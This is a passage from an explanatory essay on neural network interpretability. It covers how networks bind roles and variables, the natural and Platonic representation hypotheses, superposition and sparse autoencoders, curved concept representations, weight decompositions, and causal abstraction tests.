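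With few training examples, the network failed on new prompts, so its lack of a general mechanism is unsurprising. The last row is more interesting because the network could succeed without one. If "lamp" only ever fills role A, the network can tell that the rule is ABA by seeing "lamp" in third place, without comparing it with the first word. Networks trained this way got nearly everything right on new prompts of the same kind. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that "lamp" now filled role B, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words gave wrong answers, which showed that they had scored well on ordinary test data without learning a general rule.

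Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every word had filled only one role in training. Remembering the roles of thousands of words separately is presumably harder than learning to compare two words. These networks could use a word in a role it had never filled, which Lake and Baroni's networks could not do with "jump".

Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy, and longer training could change the results. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off, a delay that resembles what researchers call grokking. A smaller network, with about half a million constants, did not show this delay. With 50 words, its flip rate was already 96% when it first reached high accuracy, while the large network's was still 0%. Li and Webb think the small network had no room for the statistical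 shortcut. Extra capacity can therefore delay a general solution, at least when the data has little variety.

They also removed the features of the transformer that seemed most useful for symbols. One version used the same numbers for queries, keys and values, another stopped sharing weights between positions, and a third used a small learned network to compare tokens instead of the usual method. The first two had flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%. Even a plain layered network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

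This doesn't contradict Marcus's example of copying binary numbers, because the networks received their inputs differently. Marcus's network had separate weights for each digit, whereas Li and Webb's plain network represents each word as a vector of 64 numbers, so other words train the same weights. It also uses the same vector for a word in every position and when producing the answer. The result shows that attention isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that design is irrelevant, because this sharing gives the network some built-in help.

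### A rotation instead of two kinds of head

The transformers that Li and Webb trained had symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they appeared to store the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the activation space, one for each role. When the rule required it, they then appeared to rotate the activations so that the right word ended up where the output layer would read it.

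The cat and dog table shows how a rotation can do this. Suppose the output layer always reads role A, which holds the cat. Rotating each row of the table 90 degrees anticlockwise changes (3, −1) to (1, 3) and (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Multiplying the new table by role A gives 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 and −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, so the output is (3, 1), the dog. The same rotation switches the output from role A's filler to the other role's filler, whatever the fillers are.

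Li and Webb tested their account by training decoders on prompts for one rule and testing them on prompts for the other. The decoders perfectly identified a word's role in the first five layers, and which word was the correct answer from the eighth layer on. So the network that learned the task from scratch and the large language model seem to solve it differently, though both first compute a role that doesn't depend on the word.

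### Binding people to their properties

Li and Webb found the same pattern in a second task, where a network had to match things with their properties. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it should answer "tall". The real prompts paired arbitrary tokens in new ways each time, so the network couldn't learn the answers in advance.

Feng and Steinhardt previously found that language models use "binding IDs" to track which property belongs to which person. The model adds the same tag to "Alice" and "friendly", and another tag to "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it looks up his tag and finds the property with the same tag. When Li and Webb swapped the tags in their own network, it gave the other person's property in 100% of cases. The rate fell to 44% when each token served only as a person or only as a property in training, and to 23% when there were only five tokens. A plain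 network without attention also reached 100%.

### How much these small tasks show

These experiments are good evidence that networks can learn to handle roles in much the same way whatever fills them, but much weaker evidence that networks have a general system of symbols. In the ABA and ABB task, the answer is always one of the two words in the unfinished example, so the network only has to choose between them. A network with one internal switch between "copy the first word" and "copy the second" would have a flip rate of 100%. That switch would work for any word, but it couldn't put one expression inside another or keep track of two clauses at once, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples require.

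Li and Webb also generated all their training data from a few symbolic rules, so a classicist can reply, as to Lake and Baroni, that the training supplied the structure. This reply is weaker for Llama3-70B, which learned to predict many kinds of text. But nobody varied Llama's training data, so that study can't show what caused the mechanism. Li and Webb suspect that the two missing kinds of head develop only with a greater variety of rules, but they haven't tested this. They also don't know how the plain network carries out the computation.

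### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A network could learn variables and still divide up the world in ways that no person would recognise. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks this is unlikely. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the idea into three claims:

- *Abstractability:* for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
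- *Human-compatibility:* these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence:* many different kinds of mind and machine learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth argues that something like the first claim has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does. If the position of every atom mattered at a distance, nobody could predict anything from a few measurements.

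In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about what they observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or "latents". A latent is natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that once you know the latent, one part of the world gives no further information about another. *Redundancy* means that each part alone is enough to work out the latent. Temperature meets both conditions for a gas in equilibrium, because any large region of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know it, the molecules in one region give no more information about those in a distant one.

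The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. This is because Bob's latent has to contain all the information that the regions share, which includes Alice's latent. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might choose the complete state of any one region as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each region alone.

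Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two weather stations each report "rain" or "dry", and they disagree on one day in ten. Since any combination of reports can occur, nothing that varies from day to day can be determined with certainty from either report alone, and a constant can't explain why the stations usually agree. But if each station has a thousand instruments that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, the majority at either station almost always matches the true weather, so the weather is close to a natural latent. Large systems with many independent parts are therefore promising places to look for natural latents.

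The theorem is weaker than the hypothesis in two ways. It assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. It also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob tracks a trillion molecules, their positions and speeds determine the temperature, but his mind may contain nothing that represents temperature. So even if a network's concepts translate into human ones, an investigator may not find a part of the network that matches any human concept.

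*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that abstractions depend on the observer, because different senses and goals make different summaries useful. A defender can reply that the observer only affects which natural abstractions a mind picks up. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would soon form one if they moved somewhere snowy. This reply is reasonable for snow but much less convincing for concepts such as "polite", which depend on what a group of people care about. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of those abstractions. The mathematics could be wrong even if the first claim is true.

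### When a network recovers the variables behind its data

The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't establish whether training would lead a network to natural latents. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* when a network will recover the hidden variables that generated its data. Recovering them is difficult because many other sets of variables fit the data equally well.

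Suppose two hidden facts, z1 and z2, are each either +1 or −1. A network could store z1 and z2, or z1 and the product z1·z2, and either pair would contain the same information. Zhang and colleagues measure the complexity of a task by its degree, the largest number of stored variables that the solution has to multiply together.

| Task: work out | Degree if the network stores z1 and z2 | Degree if it stores z1 and z1·z2 |
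|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 1 |
| z2 | 1 | 2 |
| z1·z2 | 2 | 1 |

In the second column of degrees, z2 has degree 2 because the network has to multiply z1 by z1·z2 to get it. Each column adds up to 4, so if all three tasks are equally common, neither set of variables is better. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this tie for tasks drawn uniformly at random. But if z1 and z2 each come up twice as often as z1·z2, the total is 6 for the true variables and 7 for the other set, so the true variables are better.

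Their main theorem builds on this. If simple tasks are somewhat more common than in a uniform draw, a network that solves a growing number of tasks with the lowest total complexity eventually recovers the true variables, though possibly in a different order or with reversed signs. The result depends on having many tasks, because learning those variables first is never simpler for a single task.

The theorem describes an ideal learner, and real training only roughly favours simple solutions. The proof also needs at least a few tasks whose answer is one of the hidden variables, though Zhang and colleagues suspect this condition is often unnecessary. The network's design matters too, because a solution that is simple for one design may be complicated for another. ReLU networks build curves out of straight pieces, which is why the ten-unit approximation of x² went wrong outside its range. When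 Zhang and colleagues replaced half the ReLU functions with z and z², their networks continued such curves much better beyond the training data. A similar change helped a transformer predict the motion of objects at new speeds and sizes.

The "true" variables in this theorem are the ones that make common tasks simple. If most tasks had been simple in terms of z1 and z1·z2, the same argument would have favoured those. So there is good reason to expect human-like concepts in a network trained on human writing, since people mostly write about things that are simple in human terms. There is less reason to expect them in a network trained on protein sequences, where the useful variables may have no names yet.

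### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also test for convergence directly by comparing networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks would be learning about the reality that produces them.

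Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network must solve, the fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many alternatives.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur together. Under certain conditions, the similarity they give to two observations a and b matches, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information:

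PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

For example, if forks and knives each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the idealised world, each event has exactly one picture and one description, so forks and knives appear together equally often in pictures and in text. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities. In the real world, pictures and descriptions don't match this exactly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not capture what it's like to watch a total eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

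Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches out of ten, so the networks clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong result.

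### What the networks have in common

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have no real similarity. Wider networks have more dimensions that can match by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and used the resulting scores to set a threshold. If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

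After this correction, measures that compare all the similarities at once mostly lost their upward trend. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one of these measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

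Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match in detail. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be any other car, because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the score between pictures and text for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision networks compared in the same way still had similar neighbours. The score between pictures and text also held steady when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

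Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Ten neighbours among 15 million are much closer than ten among 1,024, so part of the fall in the score comes from the change of scale. They also find that the correction for chance can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard agreement about distances as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that networks share relations between items, both near and far, without sharing distances. Its evidence for relations across the whole collection comes from the shortest set of links that connects every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88%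 of the links two networks shared were between nearest neighbours, so this test largely repeats the local one.

The cause of the agreement is also in doubt. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones. Networks with similar designs can evidently resemble one another before they have learned anything. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable without correction, so the exact figures should be read with caution. Still, they show that a high score alone is not evidence that two networks have discovered the same facts about the world.

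Similarity scores also can't establish what a representation is about. Landau and Keren point out that the disjunction problem applies here too, since two networks may group inputs identically while both represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Shared neighbours don't imply interpretable units either, because rotating the activations leaves the neighbours unchanged.

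## Can the meaning of each internal part be stated?

To find out what each part of a network stands for, researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. They have tried single neurons, directions that combine many neurons, curved surfaces and, most recently, the weights.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that means "blue". The neuron is active when the current word is "blue" and barely active otherwise, and changing its activation changes how much the model's output is about blue things. The survey defines a concept as a reusable piece of information that stays the same across contexts, and doesn't require people to have a name for it. A part could therefore have a definite meaning that nobody can yet state.

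### Single neurons

The early findings were encouraging. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus showed that filters in the early layers of an image network respond to edges, and those in deeper layers to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, researchers inspecting recurrent networks by hand found neurons that kept track of quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons. In InceptionV1, another image network, researchers found a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle.

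Many other neurons respond strongly to unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes them from "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to several kinds of input that may be related. A neuron that responds to shop fronts and shop shelves would be multifaceted, while one that responds to shop fronts and cats' faces would be polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they had studied cleanly match a single feature, but that this seems to be rare in large language models.

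In some parts of a network, such as a transformer's residual stream, there is no reason to expect a single number to mean anything, because a programmer could rotate the stream without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating hidden units with a function such as ReLU would change the result, because the function acts on each unit separately. There is therefore some reason to expect features to line up with these units, but many of these units are polysemantic too.

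### Three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three features: French text (A), open brackets (B) and dogs (C). Their directions can be 120 degrees apart, since three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles. A could be (1, 0), B (−0.5, 0.87) and C (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are present, their vectors add up. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds up the products, and a ReLU turns any negative total into zero.

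| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature can be read cleanly when it is active alone. When two are active at once, each reads at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The layer represents three distinct features, and later layers can use each of them, but someone who looked only at unit 1 would see it respond to French, brackets and dogs, and would call it polysemantic.

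The arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. If each of three features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 5% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two units. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can fit many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues suggest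 that a real network may work like a noisy version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

These experiments show that superposition happens in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which it treats as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

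### Dictionaries of directions

If a real network's features are overlapping directions, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a direction. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes a list f of strengths, one for each item and none of them negative. The decoder then adds up the items in those proportions to produce an approximation, x̂. Training minimises

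|x − x̂|² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the approximation error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more items are active, and the constant λ sets its weight. For the layer with two units, an ideal dictionary would have three items, one each for French, brackets and dogs.

To interpret an item, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most, or ask a language model to describe what those inputs have in common. Many items look meaningful. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million items on one of the company's language models, and one item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

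Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find such items easier to make sense of than neurons. They recruited 481 people online. Each trial showed nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary item, nine contrasting pictures, and two more pictures, one of which belonged with the first nine. People had to choose that one, which should be easier if the first nine share an obvious pattern. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

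| Image network | Neurons | Dictionary items |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrasting pictures of similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrasting pictures of similar subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues added the second test because people could sometimes succeed in the first without seeing the pattern, for example by noticing that only the contrasting pictures showed monkeys. The dictionary items did better every time, but only by about four to nine percentage points. Colin and colleagues used a simpler method than a sparse autoencoder and built a small dictionary from the 300 pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, so the comparison may not apply to dictionaries of a whole layer. People also only had to recognise a pattern, which is easier than describing it.

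### Whether the items are the network's own

A dictionary might make a network easier to describe without listing the features the network actually has. Researchers had hoped for a canonical list, one that is unique, complete and made of items that can't be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing eight dictionaries they had trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 items.

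In an experiment they call stitching, Leask and colleagues inserted items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An item that improves the approximations of activations contains information the smaller dictionary lacks, while one that worsens them repeats information the smaller dictionary already covers, so that information is counted twice. They found items of both kinds. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which had 768 items. The smallest dictionary was worse at approximating activations for text where that item was active. Larger dictionaries kept adding new information in this way, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

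Larger dictionaries also merged features that smaller ones kept separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can describe every coloured shape, but a blue square needs two active items, "blue" and "square". With nine items, one for each combination, a blue square needs only one. The penalty on active items therefore favours the larger dictionary, even if the network has only six features.

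Leask and colleagues looked for merged items by training another sparse autoencoder on the items of a dictionary instead of on the model's activations. The new autoencoder rewrote each item in the 49,152-item dictionary as a sum of about four "meta-items" from a list of 2,304. An item for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that begin with a capital E. An item for rugby included sports, words that begin with R, and Ireland, among other things. Given only descriptions of the meta-items, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right dictionary item out of five 73% of the time.

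These breakdowns are less conclusive than they look. They accounted for only 55% of the variation among the items. The direction for Einstein might also lie close to the one for scientists because the model treats Einstein like other scientists, not because it builds one representation out of the other. But the two experiments together are good evidence that making a dictionary larger doesn't bring it closer to a canonical list. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and leave open whether another method could find such a list.

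The items also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 items on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The dictionaries shared only 30% of their items. The items that reappear are the more important ones, which makes the low overlap less of a problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that these stable items carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and the model's predictions. The unstable items mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording.

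Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although the directions of the unstable items differed between runs, groups of these directions covered the same small regions of activation space. The network may therefore have features there that take more than one direction to represent.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Days of the week are a natural example of such a feature because they form a cycle. Suppose a network places them at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Together the two numbers identify each day, and "day of the week" is a good name for the whole circle, but neither number has a natural name of its own. The first, for example, is high for Monday and low for Thursday and Friday, and we have no word for that property.

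A circle also behaves differently from a line when researchers intervene. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day. The shorter path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 article by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting networks, describes an experiment where this difference matters. Researchers trained a network on a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The network predicts the next picture from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. Its activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved them in a straight line between two positions, the picture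 became garbled. Sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there.

The same article shows how a dictionary can split a curve into items whose labels don't reveal it. In a language model, words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" form a smooth curve that runs from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder needs 23 items to cover it. Automatic labels for these items include words that begin with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history, parties in a legal case, and the sides of triangles. Most of the labels concern spelling or subject matter, and none mentions how words sound at the end. The experiment with the car shows that the network uses its curve, but the article reports no such intervention for the rhymes.

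In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem more systematically. They found curves or surfaces for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's next-word probabilities also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

They identify three ways in which a dictionary of straight directions can cover a curve:

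- *Capture:* the same few items describe every point on the curve, much as latitude and longitude describe every place on a map.
- *Shattering:* each item covers only its own small stretch.
- *Dilution:* many items cover stretches of different sizes that partly overlap.

Dictionaries trained on real models mostly showed dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one item responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its own part of the scale, but you can see the whole scale only by looking at the items together. Bhalla and colleagues recovered many of the shapes by grouping items by how often they were active together. They also think curves explain why dictionaries differ from run to run, because a curve can be divided into parts in many equally good ways.

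In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun, also at Goodfire, changed the tool by replacing single directions with blocks of directions that become active together. They then measured how many dimensions each block used in DINOv3, an image network. Each block had 16 dimensions available, but most used between two and four. A method that offers 16 dimensions is likely to find more than one, so it is more informative that most blocks used so few than that they used more than one.

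Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve neurons in InceptionV1, which had been among the best examples of neurons with a clear meaning. They found that one block covered the full rotation of a curve, and that the curve neurons were fragments of it. Some of these neurons had puzzled researchers by responding at two angles 180 degrees apart. They do this because they reflect a component of the block that repeats every 180 degrees. The neurons did have meanings that people could state, but "the angle of the curve" describes the same part of the network more simply.

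### Pieces of the weights

Even a perfect list of features would leave out how the network uses them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) studies this computation by splitting a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces.

Each piece reads one direction and writes another. For example, the weights [[2, 2], [1, 1]] add two inputs together, then send twice the total to one unit and the total itself to another. The four weights together do something easy to describe, although no single weight means "add the inputs". The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any given input. The model must also give nearly the same output when the pieces not needed for that input are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. During training, the method searches for the combinations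 of removals that change the output most.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a small language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many were easy to describe. One responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to forms of the verb "to be". Pieces in the attention layers usually spread across several heads, so a researcher who examined one head at a time would have missed them.

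A sparse autoencoder can always use extra items to divide a feature more finely, but this method seems to avoid that. When Braun and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. This is because of the requirement about combinations. If the method divided one piece into many narrow copies, most of them would count as unneeded on any given input. The model would still have to work with those copies switched on, and their combined effect would spoil its output.

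The descriptions of these pieces cover real parts of the computation, but leave out much of what makes the model good at predicting text. With only the pieces that the method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. With the other pieces partly removed at random, it did about as well as the original had after 27%. A longer search also found damaging combinations that made the output completely different from the original.

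### One weight at a time

The smallest part of a neural network is a single weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines how often it is possible to describe briefly when a weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

Researchers expected the meaning of each part to be easier to state in networks with few connections, such as those that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, the program sets all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains. They can then trace how such a model counts nested brackets, starting with a component that detects an opening bracket.

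Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's procedure has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Give those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short tests, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where a test is true. This must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the test is false must undo at most 25%. The test must also be false at least half the time, so that it can't succeed by being true almost everywhere.
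4. Repeat the check on ten samples of new text.

| Network | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

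According to the paper's summary, 12 to 31% of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a short description, but the strictest test gives only 10 to 15%. In ordinary networks, most of the descriptions that seemed to work failed on new text, which suggests that they fitted chance patterns in the first sample.

In one sparse network, a neuron responded to numbers in general. Some of its nine incoming weights mattered for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers. So even a neuron with a clear label can have parts with more specific labels.

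The descriptions specify when a weight matters, such as at "import", but not how it changes the prediction there. The true share of describable weights could be higher, because the tests can refer only to nearby tokens. A weight that mattered whenever a text mentioned a person would fail the tests, although a reader could easily describe it.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of this research is based on the idea that a network is a large collection of nameable features. Its critics call this the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network represents is a direction, and each direction has one meaning a person could state. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely. The weaker hypothesis that networks represent *many* things as directions has plenty of support.

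Elhage and colleagues came close to the strong version when they suggested defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. But they weren't firmly committed to this definition, and they wanted to allow for features that people don't yet understand.

One objection is that the world doesn't come divided into single concepts. "Dog" could be one feature, or a hundred features for different breeds. Splitting features further can eventually produce a dictionary with one entry for every training input, which explains nothing. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a man with a perfect memory similarly gives every number its own name, and can't see why this is worse than a system of digits.

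A second objection is that some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. When people add 47 and 38 on paper, they carry a 1. That 1 doesn't stand for anything in the question or the answer, and someone who didn't know the method couldn't work out its meaning from a list of sums in which it appeared. A network may well use similar intermediate values. Researchers who interpret a network's parts by the inputs that activate them would probably find such values meaningless, even if each had an exact role.

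The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the more basic problem that a system can know something without containing any part that represents it. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of continuations favours it. The program stores a score for the move, but the reason for the score is spread over the whole search. Similarly, finding the direction for a simple feature such as Arabic text shows where a network stores the result, but not how the network recognises Arabic. If every step in explaining how it does so needed another part with its own meaning, the explanation would never end.

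Curved representations are evidence against the claim that networks represent everything as directions, especially when the network computes with them. Goodfire reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a general mechanism for addition that works on circular representations of numbers. A circle suits this task because rotation can add to a number, as moving a clock's hand forward adds hours, but no single direction in the circle stands for the number.

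Supporters can reply by widening the definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure, including curves and surfaces, that predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour accordingly. This seems the right response to the evidence, but it gives up the idea of a simple catalogue of features. Researchers couldn't just list a curve, because they would still have to explain the computations that use it.

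### The network or the choice of units

Colin and colleagues' comparison of ResNet50 and VGG16 suggests that the choice of units can change which network looks clearer. People found no significant difference between the two when judging neurons, but ResNet50 was clearly better when they judged dictionary items. Its items were spread over more neurons, as superposition would produce, so testing only neurons made it look less legible than it was. Fel and colleagues say that any method of splitting up activations is a hypothesis about how the network organises them. If the resulting labels make no sense, that hypothesis may be wrong.

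The share of parts that can be described also depends on the network. Two of the networks in the study of single weights had the same design and learned from the same stories, but training forced most of the weights to zero in only one of them. Reliable descriptions covered 9.6% of the remaining weights in this sparse network and 1.5% of the weights in the ordinary one. Since the units and the test were the same, the difference must come from what the networks had learned. Training a network differently can therefore make it easier to interpret, although forcing most weights to zero tends to make a model less capable.

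Single weights may be poor units for interpreting ordinary networks, and Braun and colleagues found parts with clear roles in one such network. But nobody has found a set of units that people can understand and that together reproduce everything an ordinary language model does. Better units may explain more of the remaining computation, though some of it may be like the 1 carried in addition, which has a precise role in the calculation but no meaning apart from it.

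## When is a higher-level description true of a network?

A simple description of how a network does one task, such as "it checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results", may be true even if nobody can label all the network's parts. Causal abstraction is a way to test such descriptions by intervening on the network.

### What a probe can't show

Finding a property in a network's activations is not enough, because the network may never use it, as with the extra unit in network B that had no effect on the output.

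A powerful probe may also compute the property on its own. Suppose a layer merely copies two inputs, x1 and x2. A probe with its own hidden layer could learn to predict from these copies, with perfect accuracy, whether exactly one input is on, even though the network hasn't computed this yet.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test a higher-level description by swapping activations between inputs. Their example is a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two and then the third, and a probe might find the sum of the first two somewhere in the network. To check whether the network uses this running total, one can run it on 4, 5 and 6, copy the activations at that place, and insert them while the network runs on 1, 2 and 3. If the network uses the running total stored there, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it doesn't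 use those activations, the output will still be 6.

### The test on two small networks

The full test has four parts:

- *Algorithm:* a procedure with named variables between its input and its output.
- *Alignment map:* a rule that matches each variable to some part of the network, and the activations there to values of the variable.
- *Interchange intervention:* run the network on one input, the source, and copy the part that matches a variable into a run on another input, the base. Then make the same swap in the algorithm.
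- *Accuracy:* the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

If accuracy is 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map, at least for those inputs.

The two small XOR networks, A and B, illustrate this. The algorithm "either, but not both" has two variables. "Either" is true if at least one input is on, "both" is true if both are, and the answer is yes if "either" is true and "both" is false. In network A, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is active only when both are. The natural map matches h1 to "either" and h2 to "both", and treats any value above zero as true. An output above 0.5 means yes.

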